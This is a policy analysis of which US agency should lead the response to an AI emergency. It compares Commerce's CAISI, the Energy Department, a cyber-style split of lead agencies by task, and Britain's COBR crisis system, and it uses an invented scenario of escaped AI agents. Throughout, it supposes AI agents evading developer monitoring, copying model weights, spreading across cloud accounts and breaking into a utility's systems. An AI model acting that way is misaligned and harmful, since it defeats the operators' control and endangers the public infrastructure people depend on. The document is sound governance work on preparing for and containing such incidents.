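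An AI version could work similarly. Engineers from the laboratories, CAISI and the NSA would take turns on call, and the first of them would read the developer's logs from home within the hour. The vetted experts in the reserve that Trump ordered in June could join them. The team would be harder to keep ready than its nuclear counterpart. A nuclear scientist's training stays useful for decades because the physics of uranium does not change, while AI developers replace their models every few months. The people who know a new model best will usually be those who built it, so the team would need them on the call.

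### Where Congress has considered putting AI oversight

Bills in Congress have mostly dealt with AI testing and regulation, and hardly at all with emergencies. They still matter to the choice of lead agency. Under the nuclear annex's rule, that choice can depend on which agency is the regulator. AI has no such regulator, but a law giving one agency power over frontier developers would create one.

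The clearest comparison of the options is a framework that Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published in April 2024. They wanted to prevent the most powerful models from helping anyone mount a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attack, and proposed that developers of such models notify the government, protect them from theft and obtain a licence before release. They offered four possible homes for this work:

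- an interagency body, similar to the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks
- the Commerce Department, using NIST and the bureau that administers export controls
- the Energy Department, with its laboratories, its supercomputers and its long experience of guarding nuclear secrets
- a new agency

The framework left the choice between them open. In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce. The bill lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended.

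Other senators have preferred Energy. Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski proposed in July 2024 that the department assess AI risks as part of a larger research programme. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went much further with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. It would require Energy to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days, and would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part and hand over information on request, which could include a model's code and weights. Releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for loss of control as well as for weapons, and Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. It had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless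 Congress passes it before its session ends in January.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would strengthen Energy's claim to lead more than computing power does. Energy's laboratories would already have the model and the right to question its developers, so they could start work in an emergency without first asking for access. But the bill would also make penalties the basis of the government's main relationship with the AI companies. Supporters of CAISI fear that the companies would then tell the government as little as their lawyers allowed.

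The bills that have moved this year would instead strengthen CAISI. In June, the House Science Committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A separate proposal by Representative Ted Lieu, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), opens with a section on CAISI. Both will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress unless they pass first. Obernolte's party will be in the minority by then, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming Democratic committee leaders are already defending their jurisdictions against a proposed select panel on AI.

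### What stands against Commerce

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants CAISI expanded, puts its operating budget at $15 million. Both figures are well below the $59.2 million CNAS asked for, which would be enough for 100 staff, and the close to $100 million Obernolte thinks the centre needs, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. More funding would not solve the whole problem, because people who can evaluate frontier models can earn far more building them.

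The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Commerce hired one in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent director in November. By then CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on AI systems no longer appeared.

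Supporters answer that a small office can lead if its job is to make judgements and bring agencies together, and that an underfunded office should be given more money. The call for more resources has unusually broad backing. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that Congress has neither authorised the centre by statute nor funded it properly. Kratsios spoke in January, but the budget AP reported in November was still $10 million.

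CAISI's weak standing inside the administration is a separate problem, and it may be the more damaging one in a crisis. The June orders gave it little to do. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that the White House was reining it in, according to a letter defending the centre published by Office of Senator Budd (2026). In October the White House was planning to bring in three senior CAISI officials to report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. In that article, a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. Two former officials later told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

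Some people welcome the change because they think staff closer to Trump would have more influence and perhaps more money. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Either way, the move weakens the argument for Commerce. If the government's best evaluators work for the President's staff, the principle that the people who understand the model should lead favours the White House.

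Establishing the centre in law might reverse this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a statute would at least protect it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. However, the National Cyber Director's office lost influence even though it was established by statute.

CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and a company in trouble could stop cooperating. CNAS mentions a frontier developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against working with the government on chemical, biological and nuclear tests, for fear of liability and regulation. Lawyers would presumably be more cautious after an accident. The reply is that companies have told CAISI things they had no duty to tell anyone, which may be worth more on the first morning than a power that takes days to use. This is plausible for a developer that wants help.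 It does nothing about the foreign cloud company that has never heard of CAISI. (Commerce does have compulsory powers over exports, but a different bureau holds them.)

Commerce's purpose could also conflict with leading an emergency response. NIST's mandate for CAISI includes resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and the first of five focus areas on a slide from NIST (2026) is to support the spread of AI through the economy. An official with that brief might hesitate to tell the country that an American model was out of control. Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the regulatory role to what is now the NRC. The promotional half eventually became part of the Energy Department, which has its own conflict today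 because the 2024 memorandum told it to help speed up permits for AI infrastructure. Both departments therefore have an interest in AI's success.

### What stands against Energy

The Energy Department's laboratories know a great deal about the harm AI might help someone do, but much less about how AI companies work from day to day. In the invented case, the urgent questions are about customer accounts, access logs and which engineer approved what. CAISI deals with the companies regularly, and the NSA has more experience than Energy in hunting intruders. The June executive order gave Energy no task. Energy's claim to lead is strongest when a model has helped someone with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, because then the most important judgement is about the weapon.

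Still, the laboratories' knowledge is wider than this objection suggests. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, which Energy also owns, wrecked a large diesel generator in a 2007 test by sending it commands over a network, and the laboratory has studied attacks on industrial controls ever since. Its staff might be more useful to the water utility than anyone at CAISI. Energy also led the federal response to the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a private company.

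Horizon thinks some of CAISI's evaluation work could move to Energy's laboratories if the centre shrinks further. Kratsios named Energy as one possible home for testing weapons risks when CAISI's future was last in doubt, in mid-2025. If the work moved, Energy would gradually get to know the companies as CAISI does now, but that prospect is a poor reason to choose Energy for an emergency this winter.

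### Advising the lead

Many people who accept the argument from expertise still would not put Commerce or Energy in charge. They would have CAISI and the laboratories report what the model is doing to a lead elsewhere in government, who would make the decisions. The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania is a good precedent for them. On its third day, in March 1979, officials at the NRC's headquarters heard that a helicopter had measured 1,200 millirems an hour above the plant. The figure happened to match one they had calculated for people on the ground, and they advised the state to evacuate. Governor Dick Thornburgh checked before acting, and in the end advised only pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave.

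Although the NRC had licensed the plant and had more expertise than anyone else in the government, its first important judgement was wrong. President Carter then sent Harold Denton, a senior NRC engineer, to the site. Thornburgh and the public came to rely on Denton because he could explain the reactor in plain words. But the governor decided who should leave home, and he was in a better position to do so because he had to weigh the dangers of a panicked evacuation against the radiation.

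An adviser's correct information can also go unused. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, NNSA teams flew instruments around the plant and mapped a band of contamination running north-west. The United States gave Japan the maps within days. Japanese officials admitted the following year that the agencies that received the maps had not passed them to the prime minister's office. Meanwhile, some residents had fled in the direction the contamination had spread. Supporters of a technical lead can fairly say that this would not have happened if the people who made the maps had been in charge.

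A plan could reduce that risk without giving Commerce or Energy the lead. CAISI could use TRAINS to produce one joint assessment, so that the lead would not receive competing opinions from CAISI, the laboratories and the NSA. The person presenting it would need a seat in the Unified Coordination Group and direct access to the decision-maker. The lead could still overrule the assessment, provided it recorded the reason.

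Some supporters would give the technical agency both a seat and the final say on whether the model is contained. Other agencies would make the decisions about the criminal investigation, the utility and the public. The technical agency would then lead one part of the response, much as different agencies already lead different parts of the response to a cyber incident.

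## The case for splitting the lead by task, as in cyber incidents

In a serious cyber incident, the government already splits the lead by task. Each of several agencies leads one line of effort, such as investigating the attacker or repairing the victim's systems, and no single agency leads the whole response. A similar plan for AI would let a technical agency lead on the model while others led on the investigation and the water utility. Supporters argue that no department would have to take direction from a rival, and that the officials concerned already know the arrangement. In the invented case, the cyber rules would apply from the start anyway because AI agents have entered two computer networks.

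### Who does what in a cyber incident

President Obama set up this division of labour in July 2016 with Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). The directive, *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (White House, 2016), defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that endangers computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. An incident is significant if it is likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Neither definition requires an attacker, so an AI agent that broke into a utility by accident could cause a significant cyber incident.

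Obama gave the investigation, which the directive calls threat response, to the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, because a foreign state might be behind many significant incidents. The FBI gathers evidence, works out who is responsible and looks for ways to disrupt them. Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads asset response, helping victims protect their systems and warning others with the same weakness. Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination* quotes a message about the directive that compares a cyber incident to arson, with the asset responders as firefighters. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which includes combining what the agencies know about a threat and finding the gaps.

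A federal agency that is a victim runs a fourth line of effort, covering its own operations, customers and staff. When the victim is a company, the government normally leaves this work to the company. A victim agency also decides when to restart its systems. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), it keeps that decision even if the incident affects several agencies or a public service, though the White House budget office and the lead agencies then send the agency a joint written recommendation. The defence secretary manages both the threat response and the asset response on military networks, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same on intelligence networks.

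### The groups that connect the agencies

The Cyber Response Group coordinates policy at the White House level. In 2016 its chair was the President's cybersecurity coordinator, and its members came from the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It hears disputes the agencies cannot settle, and sends options to the Deputies Committee when it needs a higher-level decision. Commerce's seat on the group would be useful in an AI emergency, since the Commerce Secretary is not a regular member of the National Security Council.

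For each significant incident, the agencies can also form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. It normally includes the FBI, CISA, the intelligence director's office and the agency responsible for the affected sector, such as the EPA for water. Companies may join. The Cyber Response Group or the NSC's senior committees can order one, or any two agencies that regularly attend the Cyber Response Group can ask for one. One must form if the incident hits an infrastructure operator whose failure the Homeland Security secretary judges could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

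Like other coordination groups of this kind, the cyber version leaves each agency's authority intact, and Obama did not name anyone to chair it.

Officials rate cyber incidents on a scale from 0 to 5. Matthews summarises the levels in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, and CISA's 2024 draft of the national plan explains what happens at each.

| Level | Colour | Meaning | Consequence under the 2024 draft |
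|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant | Ordinary handling |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | Ordinary handling |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences | The plan starts to apply, and some of its groups may meet |
| 3 | Orange | Measurable harm expected to security, safety or the economy | Counts as "significant"; a coordination group may form |
| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant consequences expected | As for level 3 |
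| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or lives | As for level 3 |

### A plan still in draft

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan explains how agencies, states and companies are to work together under PPD-41. Homeland Security had a first draft in 2009 but finished the plan only after Obama ordered a review, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. The final version, dated December 2016, also serves as the cyber annex to the Federal Interagency Operational Plan, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. Supporters of an AI annex would attach it in much the same way.

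Congress created CISA two years later, so the 2016 plan does not mention the agency that now leads asset response. CISA (2023) promised an update by the end of 2024, and it published a draft that December. Federal News Network's *CISA lays out how agencies, industry should respond to major cyber incidents* reported a comment deadline of 15 January 2025, which CISA later extended to 14 February. In late November 2026 Matthews still described the update as a draft. The government has therefore gone nearly two years with an outdated official plan and a newer one it has not adopted. An AI plan that needed the same agencies to agree might take as long.

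CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is more explicit than the directive about who decides what. The agencies in the Cyber Response Group set the severity level by consensus, and the NSC decides if they disagree. The Unified Coordination Group chooses the shared priorities. The agencies leading the lines of effort decide when and how to act, "in coordination with one another".

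That last rule covers the dispute between CISA and the FBI in the invented case over when to cut off the agents. PPD-41 helps resolve part of it, because the federal department owns its network and can disconnect it whatever the FBI prefers. But for the cloud accounts the company does not control, the FBI and CISA would have to agree. If they could not, the question would go to the Cyber Response Group, then perhaps to the Deputies Committee and the Principals Committee.

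### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

In December 2020 the security company FireEye found that hackers had hidden a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 customers had installed the update, and the hackers used it to get into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The United States later identified the hackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. On 13 December, the day the story broke, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the software. Agencies with the expertise first had to copy the memory of the affected machines, which preserved evidence for investigators. So protecting networks and investigating the attack could work together, at least when the hackers had already been inside for months and an extra hour made little difference.

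Three days later the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office announced that they had formed a Unified Coordination Group. No public argument over who should be in it delayed them. But by February 2021 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, were calling the response "disjointed and disorganized" and asking the White House to name a leader. (Rubio is now National Security Advisor, so he would be well placed to name one for an AI emergency.) The White House answered that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was leading the response.

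The senators' complaint is weaker evidence against a split lead than it appears. The split may have worked badly because nobody with enough authority was coordinating it. John Bolton, then National Security Advisor, abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator in 2018, and Obama had chosen the holder of that post to chair the Cyber Response Group. A new administration also took office in the middle of the response.

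In January 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on the response to SolarWinds and to a later attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software. Agencies told GAO that one central forum had improved coordination with each other and with companies. They also said that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, and that some agencies had kept too few records for investigators. These lessons came mostly from the agencies themselves, so they probably understate the problems. President Biden ordered a new Cyber Safety Review Board to review SolarWinds first, but it began with a different software flaw and never published a review of the SolarWinds response. Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

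The Colonial Pipeline attack was a more sudden emergency. On 7 May 2021 the company discovered ransomware on its business computers and shut down a pipeline that carried about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel. It called the FBI, which brought in CISA. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators a few days later that he did not think Colonial would have contacted CISA if the FBI had not done so. CISA was then still waiting for technical details.

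The White House put the Energy Department in charge of the federal response, a role that PPD-41 does not provide for. The department's *Presidential Policy Directive 41* describes its place in the scheme as coordinating the energy sector's response and sitting in the coordination group. The Transportation Security Administration, part of Homeland Security, was responsible for pipeline security. Energy was still a sensible choice, because the public's main problem was a fuel shortage, and the measures that eased it had little to do with computers. The Transportation Department relaxed limits on truck drivers' hours, the EPA waived some fuel rules, and Homeland Security let a foreign ship carry fuel between American ports. Colonial restarted the pipeline on 12 May, after paying a ransom of about $4.4 million, of which the FBI recovered roughly half.

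PPD-41 deals with the cyber side of an incident and expects a combined coordination group when there are also physical effects, so its defenders can say it was never meant to cover this. But the White House's choice shows that when one practical problem dominates an event, a President may want a single department to lead the response, even if the cyber leads keep their roles.

In November 2021, House Oversight Committee staff found that three ransomware victims, including Colonial, had no clear first point of contact in the government, even though PPD-41 had split the lead five years earlier. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, had presented the directive in 2016 as an answer to the question "who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*.

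### An AI version of the lines of effort

Nobody has adopted an AI version of PPD-41, but federal agencies have begun to describe the kind of event it would cover. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their new term, "SI control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. The AI system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cyber incident. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies advise developers to watch for and shut down unexpected behaviour, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and tell the government. The practices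 don't specify which part of the government would take charge after a developer reports an incident.

In a summary of its May workshop, NIST warned that response methods designed for ordinary software "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Workshop participants also worried that AI agent failures could unfold faster than people could respond.

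Three of the existing lines carry over to AI with small changes. The FBI would investigate, as it does now, although the cause might turn out to be a mistake rather than a crime. The October definition makes it harder to tell early on. If an outsider has tricked an agent with hidden instructions in a web page, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not count the trick as the primary cause of a control incident. On Saturday morning the developer's staff could not tell whether an outsider had tricked the agent, so the FBI would need to be involved from the first hour.

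CISA would help the water utility and the federal department, with the EPA advising on the water sector. CISA's practical difficulties are staffing and a rival coordinator. In its October strategy, CISA says it will lead national analysis and coordination to secure new technologies, including superintelligence (Help Net Security, *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical*, 2026). Yet three weeks earlier, Trump had said that his Super Intelligence Force would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators and AI firms. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes CISA as "nowhere to be seen" in that project. A utility could therefore hear from both CISA and the Force at the same time.

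The intelligence director's office would look for signs of a foreign state, which is close to its present job.

The fourth line, in which each victim looks after itself, works for the utility and the department but not for the developer. Under PPD-41, federal responders should generally defer to the affected company about notifying other companies and the public. That is reasonable when hackers have robbed the company. But a developer whose own agents are breaking into other people's systems has reasons to delay, so the government would need to take part in its response.

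An AI emergency also needs work that no line in the cyber scheme includes, such as containing the running model. The developer and the cloud companies would close most of the accounts, but someone must decide when, make sure they act together, and check that the agents have stopped. CISA could lead this at home, because it already convenes technology companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. The FBI is another candidate. In April 2021 it obtained a court's permission to delete the hackers' back doors from hundreds of American computers running Exchange without asking the owners first. That is the nearest precedent for removing a runaway agent, though the back doors stayed in place while the FBI prepared, and AI agents might move.

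Another task is to judge what the model can do. CAISI, the laboratories and the NSA would do this, as the supporters of a technical lead propose, but it would be only one line of effort among several. Other lines would depend on their judgment, beginning with the severity rating. Under CISA's draft, agencies should rate an incident using its effect on the nation, threat intelligence, the geopolitical context and expertise about the affected sector, but the draft does not list the capabilities of the software involved. An escaped model that had not yet done damage might therefore rate a 0 or 1, even though the reason to act would be what it could do next.

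One agency must also track copies of the model. The October practices single out two dangers, copying a model's weights and running a model where nobody is monitoring it. The developer knows which accounts it has found, the cloud companies can see unusual computing use, and the NSA may see servers abroad, so the agency has to combine all this into a single list. The intelligence director's office is used to merging such information, but it cannot demand a company's records, so the FBI is probably the better choice. If the weights were still missing when the rest of the response ended, the FBI would have to maintain the list for months afterward.

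Finally, the invented case needs someone to lead work with foreign governments. CISA's draft lists CISA, the State Department, the Justice Department and FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the sector agencies as participants in information sharing and operations with other countries, but puts none of them in charge. That may be tolerable for a software patch, but it is less so when the United States wants another country to switch off a server within hours.

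| Line of effort | Work in the invented case | Possible lead | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Find out whether the agents escaped, or an outsider or employee released them | FBI | There may be no culprit |
| Helping victims | Remove the agents from the utility and the federal department | CISA, with the EPA | Overlap with the Super Intelligence Force |
| Intelligence support | Look for a foreign state's involvement | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Utility staff have no clearances |
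| Victims' own operations | Keep the water and the department's services running | The utility and the department | The government cannot leave the developer to manage alone |
| Containing the model | Close all the accounts together and check the result | CISA | Cloud companies may want a legal order |
| Judging the model | Predict what the agents will do if their accounts close | CAISI, with Energy's laboratories and the NSA | CAISI is small and may lack the staff |
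| Tracking copies | Keep one list of stolen weights and running agents | FBI, with the NSA for servers abroad | Companies hold most of the evidence |
| Foreign governments | Ask the other country to act on its servers | State Department | The agents may move again first |

This scheme would need changes for each kind of emergency. If someone had used a published model to make a pathogen, containing the model would be hopeless, and the health department would need a line of effort for treating patients. The FBI would still have to do its work, and someone would still have to judge what the model could teach. A split by task is easier to adapt than a single lead, because the President can add a line of effort without taking the whole response away from anyone.

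### Whether it prevents turf fights

Departments resist a lead agency partly because they fear losing work to it. PPD-41 let the FBI keep its investigations and Homeland Security keep its own work, and both had years to get used to this division before SolarWinds. That is probably one reason they could form a group in three days. Agencies that have never agreed on a division of work might spend those days arguing about it.

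Splitting the lead did not end the rivalry, though. In 2022 Congress was considering a bill to make infrastructure companies report cyber incidents to CISA. Monaco, by then deputy attorney general, publicly objected that the bill would sideline the FBI and make the country less safe. The two agencies agreed on who did what once a response was under way, but disagreed about who should get the first report, because the agency that gets it learns things the other has to ask for. Congress passed the requirement and told CISA to share the reports with other agencies within 24 hours, a reasonable compromise for ransomware but slow for AI agents that can change accounts.

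There has also been friction above the agencies, between the National Cyber Director's office and the NSC's cyber staff, though both are in the White House, according to Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in ‘unprecedented setback’* (2025). *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) reviews progress on reforms proposed by a congressional cyber commission, and its first recommendation is to give the director's office more authority. The White House's plan to fold the office into the NSC structure might remove the rivalry, but it will also change who is above the agencies when they disagree.

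Some infrastructure companies have stopped waiting for the government to fix this. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy are among the members of an alliance that started in February. Its biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. Geller connects the alliance to a loss of faith in the government's willingness and ability to help. That complaint is at least as much about capacity as about divided leadership, so a single lead with the same staff might not satisfy these companies either.

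The boundaries between agencies' roles would be newer and more numerous in an AI emergency than in a cyber incident. CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories could all claim the job of judging models, and CISA and the FBI would both have a case for leading containment. If the President wrote down the division in advance, most of these agencies would probably accept it, since each would get a role. Without a written division, splitting the lead by task would only give them more to argue about during the emergency.

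### Nobody in charge of the whole

Critics of a split lead say the response could fail even if every agency did its job well. Suppose CISA is ready to close the known accounts, but the FBI asks it to wait because the AI agents are about to reveal who controls them. CAISI reports that closing the accounts has perhaps an even chance of scattering the agents. Each agency has done its job, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether to take that risk. Afterwards, Congress could question each agency head about one part of the response, and each could truthfully say that the decision belonged to someone else.

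Supporters reply that the White House is responsible for the whole response, through the Cyber Response Group and the committees above it. They add that a split lead does not need a commander, since agencies agree most of the time and only the exceptions go to the President. That is a fair description of the design, but it makes the scheme depend on the office at the top, which has been unreliable. The coordinator's post disappeared in 2018, and at the start of December 2026 the acting National Cyber Director also held two other large jobs.

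The tasks in an AI response also depend on each other more than those in a cyber response. The FBI can usually trace hackers while CISA repairs a network, and a delay in one task does little harm to the other. To contain a model, responders need the list of its copies and a forecast of how the AI agents will react, and containment may destroy evidence that investigators need. Splitting the lead lets agencies work in parallel, which is less useful when most of them are waiting for the same decision.

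One remedy would be to let the agency in charge of containment decide if the leads could not agree within an hour. Its decision would stand until the White House overruled it. Under PPD-41, each federal department already has a similar power to decide when to restart its own systems. The agency could choose wrongly, and an hour is an arbitrary limit, but everyone would know who had decided. The rule would not give the agency any power over a cloud company that refused, and it would work only if the FBI accepted it before losing a dispute.

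A less drastic remedy is to give the coordination group a chair. CISA's draft suggests that CISA may act as the group's secretariat, which would organize its work but not settle its disputes. A chair could also speak to the public, report to Congress on the whole response and take disagreements to the White House immediately, without commanding anyone. PPD-41 already requires a review of each coordination group within 30 days, but the chair of the Cyber Response Group directs it, so the White House is partly reviewing itself. The independent board that CNAS proposed for AI incidents would be a better reviewer.

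Even if the group had a chair, its officials would each answer to a different cabinet member, and some would need to check with their departments before agreeing to anything. Britain's crisis system deals with this by having the ministers themselves meet.

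## The case for a central crisis room, as in Britain's COBR system

In Britain, senior ministers could meet and settle a dispute like the one between CISA and the FBI the same day. The meeting is called COBR, after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms in London. Permanent staff in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, run it. Supporters of an American version think the choice of lead agency would matter less if the US government had a standing crisis room like this, with a chair who could settle disputes between departments.

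### How COBR works

*The Amber Book* (UK government, 2025), the Cabinet Office's handbook for crises of every kind, sets out the procedure. Most emergencies do not reach COBR. Local emergency services and councils deal with them, and if they need national help, one ministry coordinates it as the lead government department. The Cabinet Office takes over only for the most serious events, such as those that disrupt several sectors across the country, that the lead department cannot manage alone, or that differ greatly from anything in existing plans. An escaped AI model might therefore qualify before it had hurt anyone.

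The Prime Minister's office decides whether to activate COBR, on the advice of the Cabinet Office and the lead department. Officials called National Security Watchkeepers monitor events around the clock and can alert the Cabinet Office at any time. When in doubt, the Cabinet Office generally thinks it better to activate COBR and stand it down later. This approach would help in an AI emergency, because the first warning would probably be ambiguous.

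Officials normally meet before ministers to work out which questions ministers need to answer. The Cabinet Office's model timetable, which starts on the second day, fits both meetings into seven hours. Departments report by the end of the first hour, and an hour later the COBR staff issue a single account of the situation for everyone to work from. Officials meet at hour three. The departments then report again, and ministers meet at hour seven.

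The Cabinet Office can run meetings day and night at the start of a crisis, but AI agents that can change cloud accounts would keep acting between meetings, so ministers would often be discussing a situation that had already changed. The more useful provision for an AI emergency is the "Crisis Senior Responsible Owner", a senior official who coordinates the response and can make interim decisions until ministers next meet.

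The Prime Minister can chair the ministers' meeting or leave it to a Cabinet Office minister or the head of the lead department. The chair is supposed to set aside their own department's priorities, which is hard for a minister whose officials wrote the briefing. COBR has no fixed membership, but those who attend must be able to commit their departments on the spot, so decisions don't have to wait while officials go back and check.

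When ministers meet in COBR, they meet as a Cabinet committee, so their decisions bind every member of the government, including ministers who argued against them. In the American Principals Committee, one formal objection sends the matter to the President. A British chair who is not the Prime Minister can sum up the discussion and close it, although a minister who disagrees could presumably still appeal to the Prime Minister.

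The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives COBR scientific advice but makes no decisions. The government's chief scientific adviser usually chairs it, and it can include outside academics as well as government scientists. SAGE typically meets before COBR, and the chief scientific adviser then presents its advice to ministers. Intelligence reaches COBR separately, through the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

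The chief scientific adviser can also call a "precautionary" SAGE before anyone has activated COBR, as happened in 2024, when bird flu was spreading among livestock in the United States. The scientists discussed what they did not know and what should trigger further action in Britain. A similar meeting would suit a report that an AI model had begun evading its developer's monitoring but had done no damage. That meeting would be harder to run, because scientists had studied bird flu for decades, whereas much of the evidence about a new model would come from the company that built it.

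COBR has no legal powers, so ministers have to carry out its decisions with the powers their departments already hold. If those are insufficient, the government can ask Parliament for a new law or, as a last resort, make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. No government has ever used that Act's emergency powers. COBR could agree within an hour that a cloud company should close certain accounts without having any power to make it do so.

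### Which ministry would answer for AI

The Cabinet Office lists the ministries responsible for 46 types of emergency, from plant pests to civil unrest, in *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (UK government, 2023). The ministry that makes policy on the subject usually leads, and another ministry can take over once the danger is over. For example, the environment ministry responds to floods in England, while the housing ministry leads the recovery. Each lead department is supposed to plan for its risks and choose in advance the official who would run the response.

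AI is not on the list. The Cabinet Office left out a few risks on national security grounds, so AI may have a secret entry, but that would not help a developer who needed to know whom to call. The government's 2023 National Risk Register discussed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens a country, and the Cabinet Office does not assign lead departments to chronic risks.

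Under the usual rule, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would lead because it makes AI policy. But the Home Office could also claim the lead, since it runs the immediate response to domestic terrorism and other significant national security incidents.

The list has no single lead for cyberattacks either. The lead depends on which sector the attack disrupts, so the Treasury would lead on an attack on banks and the health ministry on one on hospitals. If the invented case happened in England, the environment ministry would lead on the water utility, and the Cabinet Office would support the government department whose network the agents had entered. Neither the environment ministry nor the Cabinet Office would obviously be responsible for the model.

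In Britain, if it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response, leading it where necessary, until the Prime Minister's office names one. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, acts as the senior official in charge until he or she appoints someone else. Homeland Security's role under Bush's 2003 directive looks similar on paper, but Presidents have mostly not relied on it. The Cabinet Office's role is easier for other ministries to accept because it is temporary and belongs to the Prime Minister's own department.

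A real attack involving AI came in late November 2026, when the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, detected an intrusion on a Thursday night and took some of its systems offline. Pylas (2026) reports in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* that the department worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber defence, and that payments continued as normal. Pylas mentions no COBR meeting.

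Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs the following Monday that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) notes that this is the government's assessment and not a completed forensic finding. Britain's existing cyber arrangements seem to have coped, but the problem was fairly familiar. Somebody was attacking a government department, which could protect itself by disconnecting. Disconnecting one victim would not stop AI agents that had escaped from their developer and were running elsewhere.

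### What the government has said about AI emergencies

In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, argued that ministers lack a clear legal power to shut down a malfunctioning AI model in an emergency, and proposed giving the government one as a last resort. The government rejected the idea, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that models would still exist abroad, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026). That is a fair objection for models running on foreign servers, but it leaves open what ministers would do about one running in a British data centre.

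By then Burnham had already given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in Cabinet. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, whose stated purpose is to promote AI's benefits while managing it safely. According to the same announcement, a bill before Parliament would require organisations running essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The announcement does not make the committee a crisis body, so an emergency would presumably still go to COBR.

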